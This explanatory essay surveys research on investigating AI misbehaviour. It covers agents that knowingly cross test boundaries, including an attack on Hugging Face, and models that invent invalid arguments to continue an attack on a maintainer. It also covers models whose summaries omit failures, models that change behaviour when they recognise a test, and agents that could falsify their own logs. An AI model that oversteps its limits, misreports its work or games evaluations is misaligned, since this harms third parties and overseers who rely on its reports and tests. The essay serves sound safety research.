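Even here the model argued itself into an interpretation of the instructions under which it had succeeded, rather than simply deciding to deceive. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in the UK institute's investigation of Mythos 5, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid and looked for them in models' answers about whether the maintainer under attack was a real person. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they tested.

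One invalid argument concerned CLAUDE.md, a file in the maintainer's project that contains instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. All the invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and this conclusion allowed the attack to continue. The pattern is suspicious because random errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. However, a model that starts a security exercise expecting everything to be simulated would also make more errors of this kind.

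Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently continued the attack even though, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A model can therefore know enough to recognise harm and never use that knowledge while working on a task.

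### The attack on Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had knowingly crossed the boundaries of their test. This meets the definition of a misaligned act, so the attack is a stronger challenge to the idea that closer inspection usually clears the model of misalignment.

An agent that knowingly crosses a boundary may not want to harm anyone on the other side. Agents might break into another company's systems only because doing so would help them complete an exercise. Such a break-in would show that the agents put success ahead of their developer's limits, which is serious, but it would not show that they had any larger plan.

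The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra regards the attack as a warning shot, an event that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. The finding that the agents recognised the limits they crossed supports this reading, because agents that knowingly cross limits may also cross new ones.

Critics have objected that the investigation's scope was narrow. A narrow investigation can still establish what particular agents knew at a particular time, but not how often the same models ignore limits in other work or whether other developers' models would have done the same.

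Some people doubt that even solid evidence of misalignment would matter, because a company in a race would not withdraw a profitable model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that the company would have other options. It could monitor the model more closely, even if that made the model less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. It might do so out of self-interest, since a model that sabotages research also slows the company down. This argument is persuasive for obvious sabotage but less so for a model that breaks rules to finish its work faster, because the company may benefit from that until something goes wrong.

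### Many motives for one act

Forensics has worked best where one cause dominates. With several causes, a model's statements about its motives can mislead even when they are accurate. When researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to justify its changes to the investor email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs in which it gave a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem cut warnings from 65% to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. When the model had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which matched the experimental result.

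How often Kimi K2.5 gave a warning also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, but only 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to the company's landlords. If ethical objections alone had driven the warnings, the regulator should have received more of them. Singh and Kroiz concluded that the model was also trying to protect people about to make a financial decision. Testing only one of these factors would have led to a partly wrong explanation.

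Sceptics can reasonably demand a lot of evidence before they accept that an act was misaligned. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model acted knowingly, a result four times as likely if it did than if it made a mistake raises that chance to only 17%. Three such results would raise it to 77% if they were independent. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as that the model did not recognise the test, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

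A capable model that meant to do harm might choose situations in which it could plausibly claim confusion, which would make the evidence of its intent weakest in the cases that matter most.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Investigators start by reading the model's written reasoning, but sometimes it contains nothing incriminating. *Why do models task game* reports that models often misrepresent their work without any plan to deceive appearing in their reasoning. Typically, the reasoning says only that the model will now summarise what it has done, and the summary then leaves out the failure. The study could not determine how much of this reflects an intention to deceive and how much reflects a habit with deceptive results.

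The records themselves may also be unreliable, since an agent with access to its own logs could falsify them.

If future models reason in a form that people cannot read, investigators will lose their main source of hypotheses. A tool that accurately answered yes-or-no questions about a model's thinking would not fully replace readable reasoning, because investigators would still need to know what to ask. For example, nobody would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.5 had mistaken a search result for an attack without first seeing a sign of it.

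### Tests that models recognise

Investigators usually have to recreate an incident artificially, and models can often detect the test. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that seven models tended to overstep their limits less often when told that a task was part of an evaluation, in all three kinds of risk it examined. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

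Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work in which Gemini models realised that a test was looking for a particular misaligned act and then deliberately performed it. Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that knows what a test measures from one that merely notices that its surroundings look artificial. Only the first has a clear way to manipulate the result. They found that Kimi K2.5 behaved nearly the same whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

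Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real use.

### Whether "knew" is the right word

Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking whether reading the answer in the guessing game was legitimate. It said yes about 80% of the time when it had just cheated this way itself, but never when they presented the same conduct as someone else's. People also judge themselves more leniently than others, but the gap is seldom this large. There may be no single answer to whether Kimi "really" believed that it was cheating, since its judgement depended on whose conduct it was judging.

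*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, rather than looking for a hidden intention. On this view, Kimi is lazy if it takes more shortcuts when there is more work to do, across many different tasks, whatever is happening inside it. Investigators can collect evidence of a motive in this sense, and it helps them predict what the model will do next. However, one isolated act is harder to judge this way, because it takes many runs to establish a pattern.

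Researchers also need cases with known answers to test forensic methods. The post describes an attempt to make a pair of cases whose records both end with $500 sent to the wrong account. In one, the model has secret instructions to send the money to an address one letter different from a friend's. In the other, the model does an honest job and the researchers then edit its record so that the wrong address appears throughout. A forensic method that works should find that the first model misdirected the payment deliberately and the second did not. Until researchers have tested methods on many such cases, nobody can say how often they mistake deliberate harm for an accident, or the reverse.
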